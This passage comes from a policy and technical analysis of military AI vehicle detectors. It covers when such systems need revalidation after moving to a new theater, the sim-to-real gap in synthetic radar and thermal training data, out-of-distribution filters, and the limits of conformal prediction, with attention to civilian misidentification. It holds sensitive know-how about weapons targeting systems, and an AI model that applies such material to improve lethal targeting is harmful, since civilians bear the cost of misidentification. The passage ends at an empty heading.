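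On the wide view, the comparison with a rifle fails because unfamiliar local buses can make a detector, unlike a rifle, more likely to target a bus. Reviewers approved the detector based on tests in certain conditions, and those tests provide little evidence of whether soldiers can direct the weapon at military targets somewhere else. The words "in some or all circumstances" support this view, since they make the circumstances part of the legal question. The 1987 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) can support either view. It limits the review to a weapon's normal use as anticipated at the time, so a state needn't foresee every misuse, but the review also doesn't cover uses that nobody anticipated.

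Retraining is a clearer case, because it changes the weapon itself. The ICRC's 2006 guide to weapons reviews covers existing weapons that a state later modifies. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of any "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of these weapons. That wording gives a stronger reason to review a retrained model used in the same place than an unchanged model used on another continent, although the unchanged model may be more dangerous. Updating a model every few weeks raises a further problem, which belongs in the discussion of retraining during a war.

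The wide view seems better for software that learned from examples, and it doesn't have to mean a full review for each move. Reviewers can approve a detector for its operating envelope and require a new decision only when an army wants to use it outside that envelope.

British policy comes closer than the American directive to treating a move alone as a reason to revalidate a system. JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, gives instructions for applying the ministry's five ethical principles for AI. The reliability principle calls for regular review and testing of a system's performance limits, particularly when systems learn over time or "are deployed in new contexts". This applies even if no one has modified the software, and the policy covers AI across defense, including analysts' tools. However, "context" is a loose term that can mean a new continent or just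 a new month. Each defense organization must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI, and the policy's effect depends heavily on how strictly that officer interprets the word.

### Limits on place, time and target

A rule can restrict where a weapon may operate instead of setting when it must be tested again. In 2021 the ICRC proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict. It would limit how long, over what area and at what scale other autonomous weapons could be used. It would also limit their targets (for instance, to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks) and the situations in which they could be used (for instance, to places where no civilians are present).

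These limits reduce the harm from a bad detector without requiring anyone to know how bad it is. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that hit a field near Bakhmut, in Ukraine, about two years earlier and killed at least two soldiers. The drones' maker said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." If only soldiers are in the field, the drones will kill no farmers there, even if the detector can't tell the two apart. Over a market town, civilians' safety would depend entirely on the same drones' recognition software. The article adds that weapons of this kind killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, though that doesn't by itself mean that software misidentified them.

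Such limits can't replace testing. A geographic limit doesn't protect civilians inside the permitted area, and a rule to attack only tanks protects a bus only if the software can distinguish the two. Moving a weapon might also bring it under the ban on unpredictable weapons, because effects that were predictable where it was tested could be unpredictable in a region where it wasn't.

Governments have discussed similar limits for years in Geneva, under a United Nations convention on conventional weapons. Their expert group agreed in 2023 that states should, when necessary, limit the targets, duration, area and scale of such weapons. In September 2026, a Ukrainian news report, UNN's *США та росія послабили правила для бойового ШІ*, said that the draft of a possible agreement no longer required a person to verify the target before a strike. Its headline attributed the change to the United States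 and Russia.

On November 21, 2026, governments agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding (The Science Diplomat, 2026, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*). The decision places no new duty on an army that moves a detector to a new war this winter.

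### Five possible triggers

The existing rules suggest several triggers that an army could write into an approval. The table compares them.

| Trigger for new tests | What it catches | What it misses | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any new theater | New terrain, allies and civilians together | Changes within a theater, such as snow | Define the theater very broadly |
| Leaving the operating envelope | Every condition on the list | Conditions nobody listed | Write a vague or wide envelope |
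| Measured distance between datasets | Visual changes, even unlisted ones | Concept shift and many base-rate shifts | Pick a lenient measure, threshold or sample |
| Fixed expiry date | Slow changes in equipment and traffic | A move the day after the tests | Renew without new evidence |
| An incident | Failures nobody foresaw | Errors nobody notices | Record the victim as a valid target |

A rule that requires revalidation in any new theater is simple, and it covers concept shift, which a comparison of images can't detect. But its effect depends on how an army defines a theater. US Central Command's area of responsibility runs from Egypt to Kazakhstan, so an army that treated each command's area as one theater could move a detector from the snowy Kazakh steppe to the coast of Oman without revalidating it. The rule also requires tests after a short move across a theater border into identical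 terrain, and officers who see this happen will start looking for exceptions.

The envelope is more precise, since it can require new tests when a system is moved into snow but not when it only crosses a border. It covers concept shift only if it lists which vehicle types the allies use. Its main weakness is that the developer usually writes it, and a wide envelope makes the system easier to sell and triggers fewer tests. An independent tester should be able to remove any condition that test results don't support.

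A measured distance sounds more objective. One common method trains a second classifier to tell old images from new ones. If it is right for a share *a* of a set containing equal numbers of both, then

distance = 2a − 1

Random guessing gives a distance of 0 and a perfect score gives 1. Snow and sand would correctly score close to 1. But footage of the same road from two cameras with slightly different color settings could also score close to 1, even if the difference hardly affects the detector. Concept shift alone would score near 0, because the images stay the same. A large distance is a good reason to look further, but an army should always run the tests that another trigger requires, even if the distance is small.

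Expiry dates are crude but easy to apply, and they require whoever wants to keep using the system to show that it still works. They suit changes too gradual to notice from day to day, such as an enemy replacing its trucks. An expiry date is harder to ignore if the software disables the detector on that date than if the date is only written in a file. During a battle, however, a commander may have good reason to extend the date, and a system that switches itself off then could get soldiers killed.

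Incidents are the only trigger on the list that comes after the harm, possibly long after. Suppose that 1 percent of a weapon's attacks hit the wrong target. The chance that 50 attacks pass without any such error is 0.99^50, or about 60 percent. If investigators recognize only one error in five, the chance of 50 attacks without a known error rises to about 90 percent. Fifty attacks without a known error are therefore weak evidence of safety. Near misses are much more informative because there are more of them. The Senate draft that Liang describes would create a repository for near misses as well as failures. This would help if units reported honestly, but they have little reason to if they might lose a weapon they rely on whenever they file a report.

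No single trigger for revalidation is good enough, but some triggers catch changes that others miss. Most of the changes that matter would be caught by requiring revalidation when conditions fall outside limits set from test results, when the system moves to a new country, or when a year has passed since the last validation. Somebody other than the commander who needs the weapon should decide whether a trigger applies.

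### A winter detector on a dry coast

Suppose an army tested a vehicle detector in February on a front in open, snow-covered farmland and approved it for 12 months. In September it wants to use the same software, drone and camera, at the same heights, in a dry coastal region with a busy port. About 1 percent of the vehicles on the coast are military, compared with 40 percent at the front. Even if recall stays at 90 percent and the false-alarm rate at 2 percent, that difference alone lowers precision from 97 to 31 percent.

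The new-theater trigger fires unless the army counts both regions as one theater. The envelope trigger fires because the ground cover, the surroundings and the share of military traffic are outside the envelope, although the camera and the height are within it. It would not fire if the envelope were defined only as "land operations, day and night". The distance between the datasets would be large, mostly because the snow has gone, and almost as large if the coast were deserted. Using this distance would correctly lead to revalidation here, but it would not detect the change in traffic, which is the greater danger.

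The expiry date doesn't require revalidation yet, because the approval has five months left, and the incident trigger doesn't either, because nothing has gone wrong so far. After the move, reviewers rejected about two in every three flags, so a rule that counted rejected flags as near misses might trigger revalidation within a day, while a rule that counted only confirmed civilian deaths might take months.

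Under Directive 3000.09, the requirements depend on what the detector is attached to. If it is in an autonomous munition, the need for the senior review is debatable, because the new environment differs substantially from the approved one but the munition is unmodified. If an operator selects each target, only the duties to monitor and to stay within the tested use apply. If the detector marks video from an unarmed drone, the directive doesn't apply. JSP 936 would call for new tests in all three cases, since the coast is plainly a new context. Under the ICRC's proposals, an autonomous munition shouldn't be used to search roads full of civilians, whatever the test results.

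The army wouldn't have to repeat every test. Results for the camera's resolution or the drone's data link should largely carry over. The army still needs to learn how the detector performs on dry ground and how often it flags the trucks, buses and port vehicles of this coast. Until it does, it could let the detector mark video for analysts, warning them that most flags may be wrong, and keep it out of any process that ends in a strike.

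## Filling gaps with simulated and synthetic imagery

The army in the last example could film the port's trucks and buses within a few days. But no army can film an enemy vehicle that has never left its owner's territory, or a war that hasn't started. Developers fill such gaps with synthetic data, training or test images that come from a simulation or a generative model instead of a sensor.

Real images are scarce even for vehicles that an army can borrow. Collecting radar images requires flying a radar over the vehicles, and *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* gives the cost of these flights as the likely reason researchers still relied on MSTAR after more than 20 years. A vehicle's radar image also changes with the viewing angle, the radar, the ground, the turret's position and the equipment on the hull. Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026), in *Fast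 Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, conclude that nobody can measure enough combinations of these. Thermal images depend heavily on the camera. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, found large differences among existing thermal datasets, so an army's archive may become much less useful when the army buys a new camera.

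### How developers make substitutes

One method is to render images from a 3D model of a vehicle. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) placed models of 15 military vehicles in panoramic scenes and varied the viewpoint, the distance and the vehicle's surface. Game engines can also render moving scenes, such as street traffic seen from a drone.

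A radar simulator calculates how radar pulses would bounce off a 3D model and the ground around it. In *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) needed two weeks on two ordinary computers to simulate MSTAR's ten vehicle types from every side. By 2026, a newer simulator, Salsa, could produce the same number of images (21,600) in about seven minutes on one graphics card.

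Generative models learn from existing pictures. Most current ones use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) describes how a developer can use them to generate a whole scene from a text description, insert a vehicle into a real photograph, or restyle an existing image, for example from day to night or from daylight to infrared.

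General-purpose image generators are trained on few pictures of military vehicles, so Fokkinga and colleagues trained theirs further on 8 or 24 photographs of each vehicle type. The results looked realistic, but the generator often drew the vehicle from the front when the prompt specified another viewpoint. Supplying an outline from a 3D model fixed this but brought back the need for a 3D model.

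Rendering and radar simulation label images correctly and automatically, because the program records which object it placed where. An image from a generative model, however, is labeled with what the user asked for. If the generator draws a T-90 with another tank's turret, the image is still labeled T-90. No method can supply knowledge that the developer lacks. A 3D model of a secret vehicle may be based on a few images or uncertain intelligence, and every image made from it will repeat any mistakes in the model.

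### What simulators get wrong

A model trained on simulated images usually does worse on real ones. Researchers call this loss the sim-to-real gap. It is a form of distribution shift in which a simulation takes the place of the original theater.

Some of the errors are in the 3D models of the vehicles. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux compared models from the internet with photographs of the MSTAR vehicles. The bulldozer's blade was raised in the model but lay on the ground in the photograph. The truck model was 40 centimeters too long and had no rear bumper or front winch. The simulation treated a log on the back of an anti-aircraft vehicle as metal. Many of these errors would matter little in a photograph, but MSTAR's radar has a wavelength of about 3 centimeters, so a misplaced fuel barrel can add or remove a bright reflection.

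Even a careful 3D model has no dents, dirt or manufacturing variation, according to the description of SAMPLE. It also won't have the improvised metal cages that crews in Ukraine have welded over their tanks to protect them from drones. The simulated ground in SAMPLE is flat and has no rocks or plants, and *Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) notes that its noise and brightness are noticeably different from those of measured ground.

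Heat is also hard to simulate. To detect drones from the ground with a thermal camera, Liiv and colleagues made 20,000 synthetic scenes by adding glowing 3D drones to generated backgrounds. The synthetic drones glowed fairly evenly, while real ones have hot and cool parts. By one measure, the sharpness of brightness changes varied across the drone more than four times as much in the real images. The researchers also adjusted the glow to keep the synthetic drones visible against their backgrounds, whereas a real drone can blend into a sky of similar temperature.

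A neural network learns these peculiarities of the simulator along with the vehicles. If every simulated T-72 comes from one 3D model, the network can rely on details that only that model has. In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) found that networks also learn the simulator's background patterns. A standard network trained on SAMPLE's simulated images was 99.9 percent accurate on simulated images and 94 percent on measured ones. When the researchers pasted the measured vehicles into other rural and urban backgrounds, accuracy fell to 88 percent.

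Cutting out the background beforehand lowered accuracy on the measured images to 70 percent, because the program that separated the vehicle and its shadow from the ground could also remove parts of them. Hiding the background helped in Shaya's experiments, which kept a fixed square around each vehicle and so avoided this problem.

### Training only on simulated radar images

The US Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE in 2019 to study the gap between simulated and measured images under favorable conditions. It pairs measured radar images of ten military vehicles, partly from MSTAR, with simulated images from the same angles. Its makers used photographs from the original flights to position each 3D model's doors, hatches and equipment correctly, so the remaining differences come mostly from the simulation.

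Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR*, trained networks only on the simulated images and tested them on measured ones. Accuracy was 64 percent with ordinary training and rose to 91 percent when they added random noise to the images, switched off random parts of the network during training, and trained it to be less than fully certain of each label. Averaging several networks raised accuracy to almost 95 percent.

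Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux showed how much this depended on the close match between simulated and measured images. SAMPLE's makers had shifted each measured image to line up with its simulated counterpart, which nobody can do for an unidentified vehicle. Without that alignment, and with other versions of the T-72 and BMP-2 added to the test, the best method scored 49 percent. Shifting the training images at random raised the best score to 66 percent.

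They then tried the methods on their own simulated images, made with the faulty 3D models from the internet. The best result was 54 percent. The training runs had all looked normal, so a developer without real test images would have had no sign of the problem.

To address this, they used domain randomization, which varies a simulation's settings so widely that real conditions may fall within the range. They varied the radar's resolution, the noise, the brightness of the ground and the position of the vehicle. They combined this with adversarial training, which alters each training image slightly to make the current network more likely to fail. Accuracy on real MSTAR images rose to 75 percent, but ranged from 48 percent for a scout car to 96 percent for a howitzer.

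Better simulation has since narrowed the gap. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) reached almost 88 percent by mixing images from two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways. The 2026 work with Salsa examined the radar waves that bounce between a vehicle and the ground. Networks scored 78 percent on real images when the simulation left out these bounces, 79 percent when the ground was perfectly flat, and 82 to 86 percent with various kinds of rough ground. Mixing nine kinds of rough ground gave about 87 percent, so developers didn't need to know which kind was right. This is consistent with several studies cited by Hofmeijer and colleagues, in which more variety helped more than greater realism, though developers can only vary the conditions they think of.

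These scores are still below the 95 percent or more that networks trained on real MSTAR images reach in the standard test. But real training images can also cover too little variation. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux found that networks trained on real images of one T-72 recognized other T-72s only 72 percent of the time.

Jang and colleagues' IRASNet has the highest score of these examples, 97.4 percent on measured SAMPLE images at a new radar angle. It learns where the vehicle and its shadow are and suppresses the rest of the image inside the network. A second component is trained to distinguish plain simulated images from altered ones, and the network learns features that make this difficult. However, an ordinary network trained on the same altered images scored 96.3 percent, so IRASNet's design added only about one point. The test also used SAMPLE's carefully matched 3D models. An army that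 has only a rough model of an enemy vehicle should expect results closer to those of Camus and colleagues.

### Adding a few real images

For radar, some researchers have used measured images to make simulated ones look more realistic. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux cite accuracies of almost 95 percent for this approach, but it didn't work for vehicle types missing from the measured images, which are the types an army most needs to simulate.

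Fokkinga and colleagues tested the value of real images more directly. They trained a detector on different mixtures of rendered images and ordinary photographs, then tested it on 449 other photographs of the same 15 vehicle types. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines precision and recall over many thresholds. The detector scored 27 when trained on 2,250 rendered images and no photographs. The table shows the other results.

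| Training images | 8 photographs per type | 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 63 | 83 |
| Generated images only | 49 | 58 |
| Photographs and generated images | 71 | 86 |
| Photographs and rendered images | 78 | 88 |
| Photographs, rendered images and generated images with outlines | 83 | 89 |

Training on the 120 photographs in the smaller set worked far better than training on the 2,250 rendered images, and training on both worked best. Adding 16 more photographs of each type raised the score about as much as adding all the synthetic images did. An army that can get those photographs should do so before spending months on a simulator. The generated images also depended on photographs, because the generator was trained on the same 8 or 24 photographs of each vehicle.

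Liiv and colleagues got a similar result with thermal images. Except for one older design, detectors trained only on the 20,000 synthetic scenes did no better than detectors trained on 100 real images. Every detector did better when trained on the synthetic scenes and then the 100 real images than when trained on the real images alone.

It isn't clear why so few real images help so much. Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest that the real images correct shortcuts that worked only in the simulation. They also cite evidence that detectors trained on real images differ from those trained on synthetic images mainly in their later layers, which combine simple features such as edges into objects. A few real images might be enough to adjust those layers.

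Generated images are a poor replacement for real ones when real ones are available. *Threats and Opportunities in AI-generated Images for Armed Forces* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained some classifiers on a generator's output and others on relevant real images from the generator's training data. The classifiers trained on real images consistently performed better.

### Simulated images as test evidence

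Developers can also test a finished system on synthetic images. In a simulator, unlike in the Air Force's missile test, they can add snow without changing the vehicle, the angle or the light, so any change in the output comes from the snow. They can also create cases that are too rare or dangerous to film, such as an ambulance next to a firing howitzer or a school bus caught in a military convoy.

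A failure in such a test gives developers something specific to check. If the detector labels a simulated ambulance as an armored vehicle, they can film a real ambulance to find out whether the detector or the simulator is at fault. A pass is weaker evidence, especially if the same simulator produced the training images, because the network has already learned patterns specific to that simulator's images.

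The 2026 Salsa experiments show that testing on simulated images can understate how often a system will make mistakes on real ones. Camus and colleagues simulated counterparts of the real MSTAR test images, using several kinds of ground. Networks trained on varied ground were 94 percent accurate on the simulated images and about 87 percent accurate on the real ones. The error rate on the simulated images was therefore only about half the rate on the real ones, even though the researchers had deliberately altered the simulated images to make them harder.

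Some conditions, however, can only be tested in simulation. An army can't obtain its enemy's newest missile launcher to test a detector on, and nobody can stage an evacuation under fire to see which cars the detector flags. Without simulated tests, the army would know even less about the system and might field it anyway. The tests are therefore worth running, but their results don't show that the system works in the real place. An operating envelope should mark any condition tested only in simulation, so that a commander can ask for other evidence before an attack.

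Developers also need to test the simulator, and looking at its images is not enough. Camus and colleagues found in 2025 that their simulated radar images were hard to tell from measured ones by eye, even though the vehicles' signatures differed noticeably. A better check is to simulate copies of real scenes and run the detector on both. If the simulator is wrong by a stable amount, the developer can correct for it:

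estimated real rate = simulated rate in the new place + (real rate − simulated rate in the paired scenes)

Suppose a detector flags 6 percent of real civilian trucks in the paired scenes but only 2 percent of their simulated copies. If it flags 3 percent of the trucks in a simulated port, adding the 4-point difference gives an estimate of 7 percent for the real port. This assumes the difference is the same in the port, which only real images from there can confirm. Developers should also compare the individual errors, because a detector that flags real fuel tankers and simulated buses might have the same overall rate on both sets by coincidence.

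Hofmeijer and colleagues cite research in which simulated tests reproduced many of the trends seen in real ones. That supports using a simulator to test whether fog impairs a detector more than snow does, but the simulator can rank the two correctly and still give badly wrong error rates.

### Civilians missing from the simulation

None of these experiments measured how often a detector flags civilian vehicles. The ten vehicles in SAMPLE and the 15 types in the photographs are all military, so a detector that labeled every city bus as a tank could have had the same score.

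Developers sometimes leave civilians out on purpose. Liiv and colleagues chose background pictures with "low human presence" because they expected few civilians in a war zone. This does little harm in a system that looks for drones in the sky. But many wars take place in towns where civilians still live, and the same choice in a system that looks for vehicles on the ground would remove the people and objects it most needs to tell apart from targets.

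The same study shows that images of harmless lookalikes can help in training. Liiv and colleagues added nearly 20,000 photographs of birds, which resemble drones in size and outline. Every detector design performed better with them than when trained on the synthetic scenes alone, even though the bird photographs came from ordinary cameras and the test images were thermal. But the test set contained no birds, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the detectors now mistook fewer birds for drones. A detector of military vehicles likewise needs images of buses, tractors and timber trucks in both its training and test sets.

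Civilian vehicles such as buses are easy to add to simulated imagery because 3D models of them are easier to find than models of missile launchers, and developers can check them against real vehicles. Everyday behavior is harder to simulate. For example, people strap pipes to the roofs of their cars, park farm machinery under nets and drive away from fighting in long columns. Developers who don't know the region will leave out many local habits, so they need help from people who have lived there.

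The designer of a simulation also has to decide how many civilian vehicles to include. Precision depends heavily on their share of the traffic, so the precision measured in a simulated test mostly reflects the designer's choice unless that share comes from a count of real vehicles.

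## Making the system decline unfamiliar targets

Developers can only film or simulate the objects they think of. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that the space of unknown inputs is very large, which makes it hard to prepare a model for them. An army can instead add a filter that detects when an object is unlike the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, detection) and withholds the label (abstention).

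In the basic scheme Inkawhich describes, a program gives each image a familiarity score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system outputs its label, and otherwise it abstains. Methods differ mainly in how they calculate the score.

### How a system scores familiarity

The simplest score is the highest probability the classifier gives to any category. It requires no extra training, and familiar objects tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones. But it fails on the combine harvester from the first section, which the classifier gave a 98 percent probability of being a tank, the same as it gave a real tank.

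The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards, which is how strong the match was:

familiarity = log(sum of exp(z_j) over all categories j)

Exponentiating a network's raw scores, adding the results and taking the logarithm gives a single number, which is the negative of the energy. The tank's raw scores of 6, 1 and 2 give 6.0, and the harvester's scores of 1, −4 and −3 give 1.0, so a threshold of 3 would separate them. This separation disappears if a network gives the unfamiliar object high raw scores too.

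Distance scores look at an earlier stage. Before a network picks a category, it turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and images of the same category usually end up close together. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a new image is from the average of a category:

distance to category k = √((f − m_k)ᵀ S_k⁻¹ (f − m_k))

Here f is the new image's features, m_k is the category's average, and S_k describes how much the category's training images vary in each direction. A deviation counts for more in directions where those images vary little. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) uses this distance to identify drones by their radio signals. The system treats a signal as unknown if its distance from the nearest category is more than three standard deviations above that category's average distance. It keeps the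 rejected signals to group them into new types later.

Developers can also train the classifier to report low confidence on unfamiliar targets. They add outliers, images that belong to none of its categories, to the training data and reward the network for spreading its probability evenly across the categories. With seven categories, the ideal output for an outlier is one-seventh each. *Training SAR-ATR Models for Reliable Operation in Open-World Environments* (Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues, 2021) points out that standard training does not teach a network to do this, and that most radar recognition systems do not account for new target types. Inkawhich later reused the unlabeled radar images from his pretraining, mostly of ships, as outliers.

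All these scores apply only to objects the system has already detected. *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) points out that object detectors learn to ignore whatever the training labels leave out. A detector may therefore treat an unfamiliar vehicle as background and never score it. To correct this, the paper inserts artificial outliers into training images and trains the detector to find them. Ignoring an unfamiliar ambulance is better than attacking it, but an operator about to approve a strike on the tank beside it would want to know that something is there.

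### The threshold and two measures

A higher threshold rejects more unfamiliar objects but also more real targets. To compare scoring methods without choosing a threshold, researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen familiar image scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and a perfect method gives 100 percent.

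The other usual measure is the share of unfamiliar images that the filter accepts when its threshold is set to keep 95 percent of familiar ones. This is closer to what an army needs to know, and the results often look much worse. The table shows results from *MahaVar* (2026) on standard, non-military images. The similar photographs show everyday objects and animals. The improved Mahalanobis score first scales all feature lists to the same length.

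| Score | Average AUROC | Unfamiliar accepted, average | Similar photographs accepted | Textures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 79% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Energy | 80% | 78% | 80% | 78% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 67% | 91% | 96% | 73% |
| Improved Mahalanobis distance | 83% | 70% | 82% | 57% |

A filter based on the energy score accepted almost four in five unfamiliar images, despite an AUROC of 80 percent. The improved distance score was the best of the four on average and by far the best on textures. On similar photographs, though, it did slightly worse than the simple highest probability, so an army worried about lookalikes can't choose a score by its average performance.

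### Near and far cases

Inkawhich varied how closely the unfamiliar input resembled the known vehicles. Each classifier learned seven of MSTAR's ten vehicle types from 25 images of each, then had to distinguish new images of those types from the unfamiliar inputs below. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Unfamiliar input | Ordinary training | Training with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| The three MSTAR vehicles left out | 82% | 84% |
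| Simulated vehicles on grass | 53% | 87% |
| Simulated vehicles on roads | 68% | 97% |
| Handwritten digits | 22% | 96% |
| Random noise | 21% | 99.5% |

Under ordinary training, the classifier did far worse than guessing on noise, usually rating random noise as more familiar than the vehicles it had been trained on. Training with outliers fixed this, but it improved the score for the left-out vehicles by only 2 points, perhaps because a network learns little from pictures of ships about the difference between two armored vehicles. Adding images of the known vehicles helped more. With outlier training, going from five images per type to 25 raised the AUROC for left-out vehicles from 67 percent to 84 percent.

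The left-out vehicles matter most for civilians because they are closer than handwritten digits to the trucks found at a port. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) describes one MSTAR vehicle, the ZIL-131, as "a wheeled general-purpose truck". A classifier trained to recognize the ZIL-131 as a target would have to reject civilian trucks of much the same shape. Inkawhich averaged over random choices of left-out vehicles, so he gives no separate figure for trucks, but a civilian truck that closely resembles a target is probably harder to reject than the average armored vehicle.

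Satellite images show the same pattern. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2025) trained a model on nine of ten kinds of land use and tested whether a filter would detect the tenth. AUROC was 100 percent for seas and lakes, 82 percent for housing and 56 percent for highways, where the filter accepted 88 percent of the unfamiliar images, probably because a satellite image of a highway consists mostly of the familiar fields and houses beside it. Their method learns from unlabeled images of the new area, which it sorts into probably familiar and probably unfamiliar. Even with the correct sorting, the AUROC for highways reached only 63 percent, so the features hardly separated highways from the rest. In *RS-OOD*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) call existing methods in general "poorly suited" to satellite and aerial imagery, partly because its scenes contain structures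 of many sizes.

Lookalike vehicles are harder to reject at a distance. *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (Safaei, VS and colleagues, 2022) tested a system on daylight and thermal images of eight vehicles, two of them civilian. The researchers trained it on five vehicles and treated the other three as unknown. The system adds a yes-or-no check for each known vehicle. If the classifier's best guess is "T-72", the T-72 check decides whether to accept it. At 1 kilometer, AUROC was 99 percent in daylight images and 96 percent in thermal ones. At 3 kilometers, where a vehicle fills far fewer pixels, it fell to 92 and 88 percent, and the results varied by 7 to 9 points from run to run. These are good scores, but the unknown vehicles came from the same collection as the known ones, whereas in a new theater both the vehicles and the conditions would be unfamiliar.

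Some tests can't reveal a problem with lookalikes. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) combined cars, buses, military trucks and tanks into a single "vehicle" class to evaluate models trained on civilian images. That is reasonable for measuring how well a model finds vehicles, but it means that detecting a bus counts as correct.

### When known targets look unfamiliar

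A new theater also changes how known targets look. Inkawhich compared the scores of vehicles left out of training with those of known vehicles seen from a new radar angle, 30 degrees instead of 15. The scores overlapped so much that a threshold strict enough to reject most of the left-out vehicles would also reject most of the known ones. He concluded that this design can't both reject unfamiliar vehicles and accept known ones seen from a new angle.

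Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether classifiers mislabel unfamiliar images, in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. The researchers, from the US Navy, the Air Force Research Laboratory and a contractor, trained classifiers on SAMPLE's simulated radar images with heavy noise added. Their filter measures how far a new image's features are from those of the nearest training image, and rejects the new image if that distance is greater than it is for 99 percent of the training set. It rejected every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise.

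The filter was much less useful on radar images. One classifier was 91 percent accurate on the simulated images without the added noise, but the filter rejected 92 percent of them. Another was 69 percent accurate on 1,345 measured images. The filter rejected 194 of its 417 wrong answers but also 212 of its 928 right ones, so accuracy on the accepted images rose only to 76 percent. At a 30-degree angle, the most accurate of the four classifiers that Rainey and colleagues examined closely also had the most rejections. Across 50 classifiers, the share of images accepted had a statistically significant correlation with accuracy on only one of four datasets, and that correlation was weak. An army therefore can't use the rejection rate in a new theater as a substitute for measuring accuracy there.

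A score can also stop working when the sensor changes. The 2026 paper *Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* tested whether a drone detector's own uncertainty could be used to separate well-placed detections from badly placed ones. With a daylight camera, the AUROC was 75 percent. With an infrared camera, it was 56 percent, barely better than guessing (50 percent), even though the infrared detector located drones about as well as the daylight one.

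### Conformal prediction

None of these scores comes with a guarantee. Conformal prediction offers one by returning a set of labels instead of a single label, with a promise that the set will contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, set out the steps:

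1. Take n labeled images that the model has not trained on.
2. For each, calculate how badly the correct label fits the model's output, for example as 1 minus the probability the model gave that label.
3. Sort these n numbers. For an error rate of α, take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold.
4. For a new image, include every label whose misfit is no greater than the threshold.

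With 999 images and an error rate of 10 percent, the threshold is the 900th smallest misfit score. If that is 0.8, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 20 percent. An image that scores 55 percent for "tank", 40 for "truck" and 5 for "personnel carrier" therefore gets the set {tank, truck}. In *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025), an image of a traffic accident in fiery light received both "fire" and "traffic collision", and the paper recommends passing such sets to a human expert. A set can also be empty. If the misfit score measures how much an image differs from a category's training examples, an unfamiliar object may fit no category, and the system then abstains, as *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) explains.

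The guarantee comes from ranking the images by misfit. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 999, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so it falls within the first 900 at least 90 percent of the time. The guarantee requires no assumption about the model, but it fails if the new images come from somewhere else. Chenni and colleagues set their threshold on simulated pictures of a spacecraft and tested it on real ones. On up to 43.5 percent of the test images, the system returned a set of positions that looked valid but did not contain the true one. They cut this to at most 3.3 percent by restyling the simulated pictures to look like the real ones, which required only unlabeled real images. An army could restyle images this way for a new sensor or season, but not for a truck missing from its collection.

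Moving between regions causes similar failures. A satellite-based air pollution model in *Conformal PM2.5 Mapping Under Spatial Covariate Shift* (2026) had a coverage target of 90 percent but reached only 65 percent in East Africa. In a test on satellite images, *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that thresholds set in regions with plentiful data, such as Europe and the Americas, did worse in the hardest region than thresholds set where data was scarce. Newer methods can restore most of the coverage, but their predictions are less specific. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) came within 2 points of a 90 percent target across five world regions, but its typical set contained seven of the 62 possible labels, too many to be much help to a reviewer trying to identify a building.

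*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) found that conformal prediction's guarantee failed both when tissue images came from other clinics and when only the proportions of healthy and diseased tissue changed. Resetting the threshold with 1,000 labeled images from the new clinics restored it. The same remedy would work for an army that could label 1,000 local images, but the army could also use those images to run a proper local test.

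The guarantee also holds only on average. If 1 percent of the vehicles are ambulances, a system can meet a 90 percent guarantee while getting every ambulance wrong, as long as it is right about 91 percent of the rest. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about samples unlike those seen before. For an unknown class, no set can contain the right label, because that label isn't on the system's list. Where the only choices are "target" and "not a target", the cautious answer is a set containing both, which gives the operator no information. Mehrtens and colleagues add that the guarantee doesn't apply separately to sets with a single label, which are the ones a weapon would act on.

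### What no filter can catch

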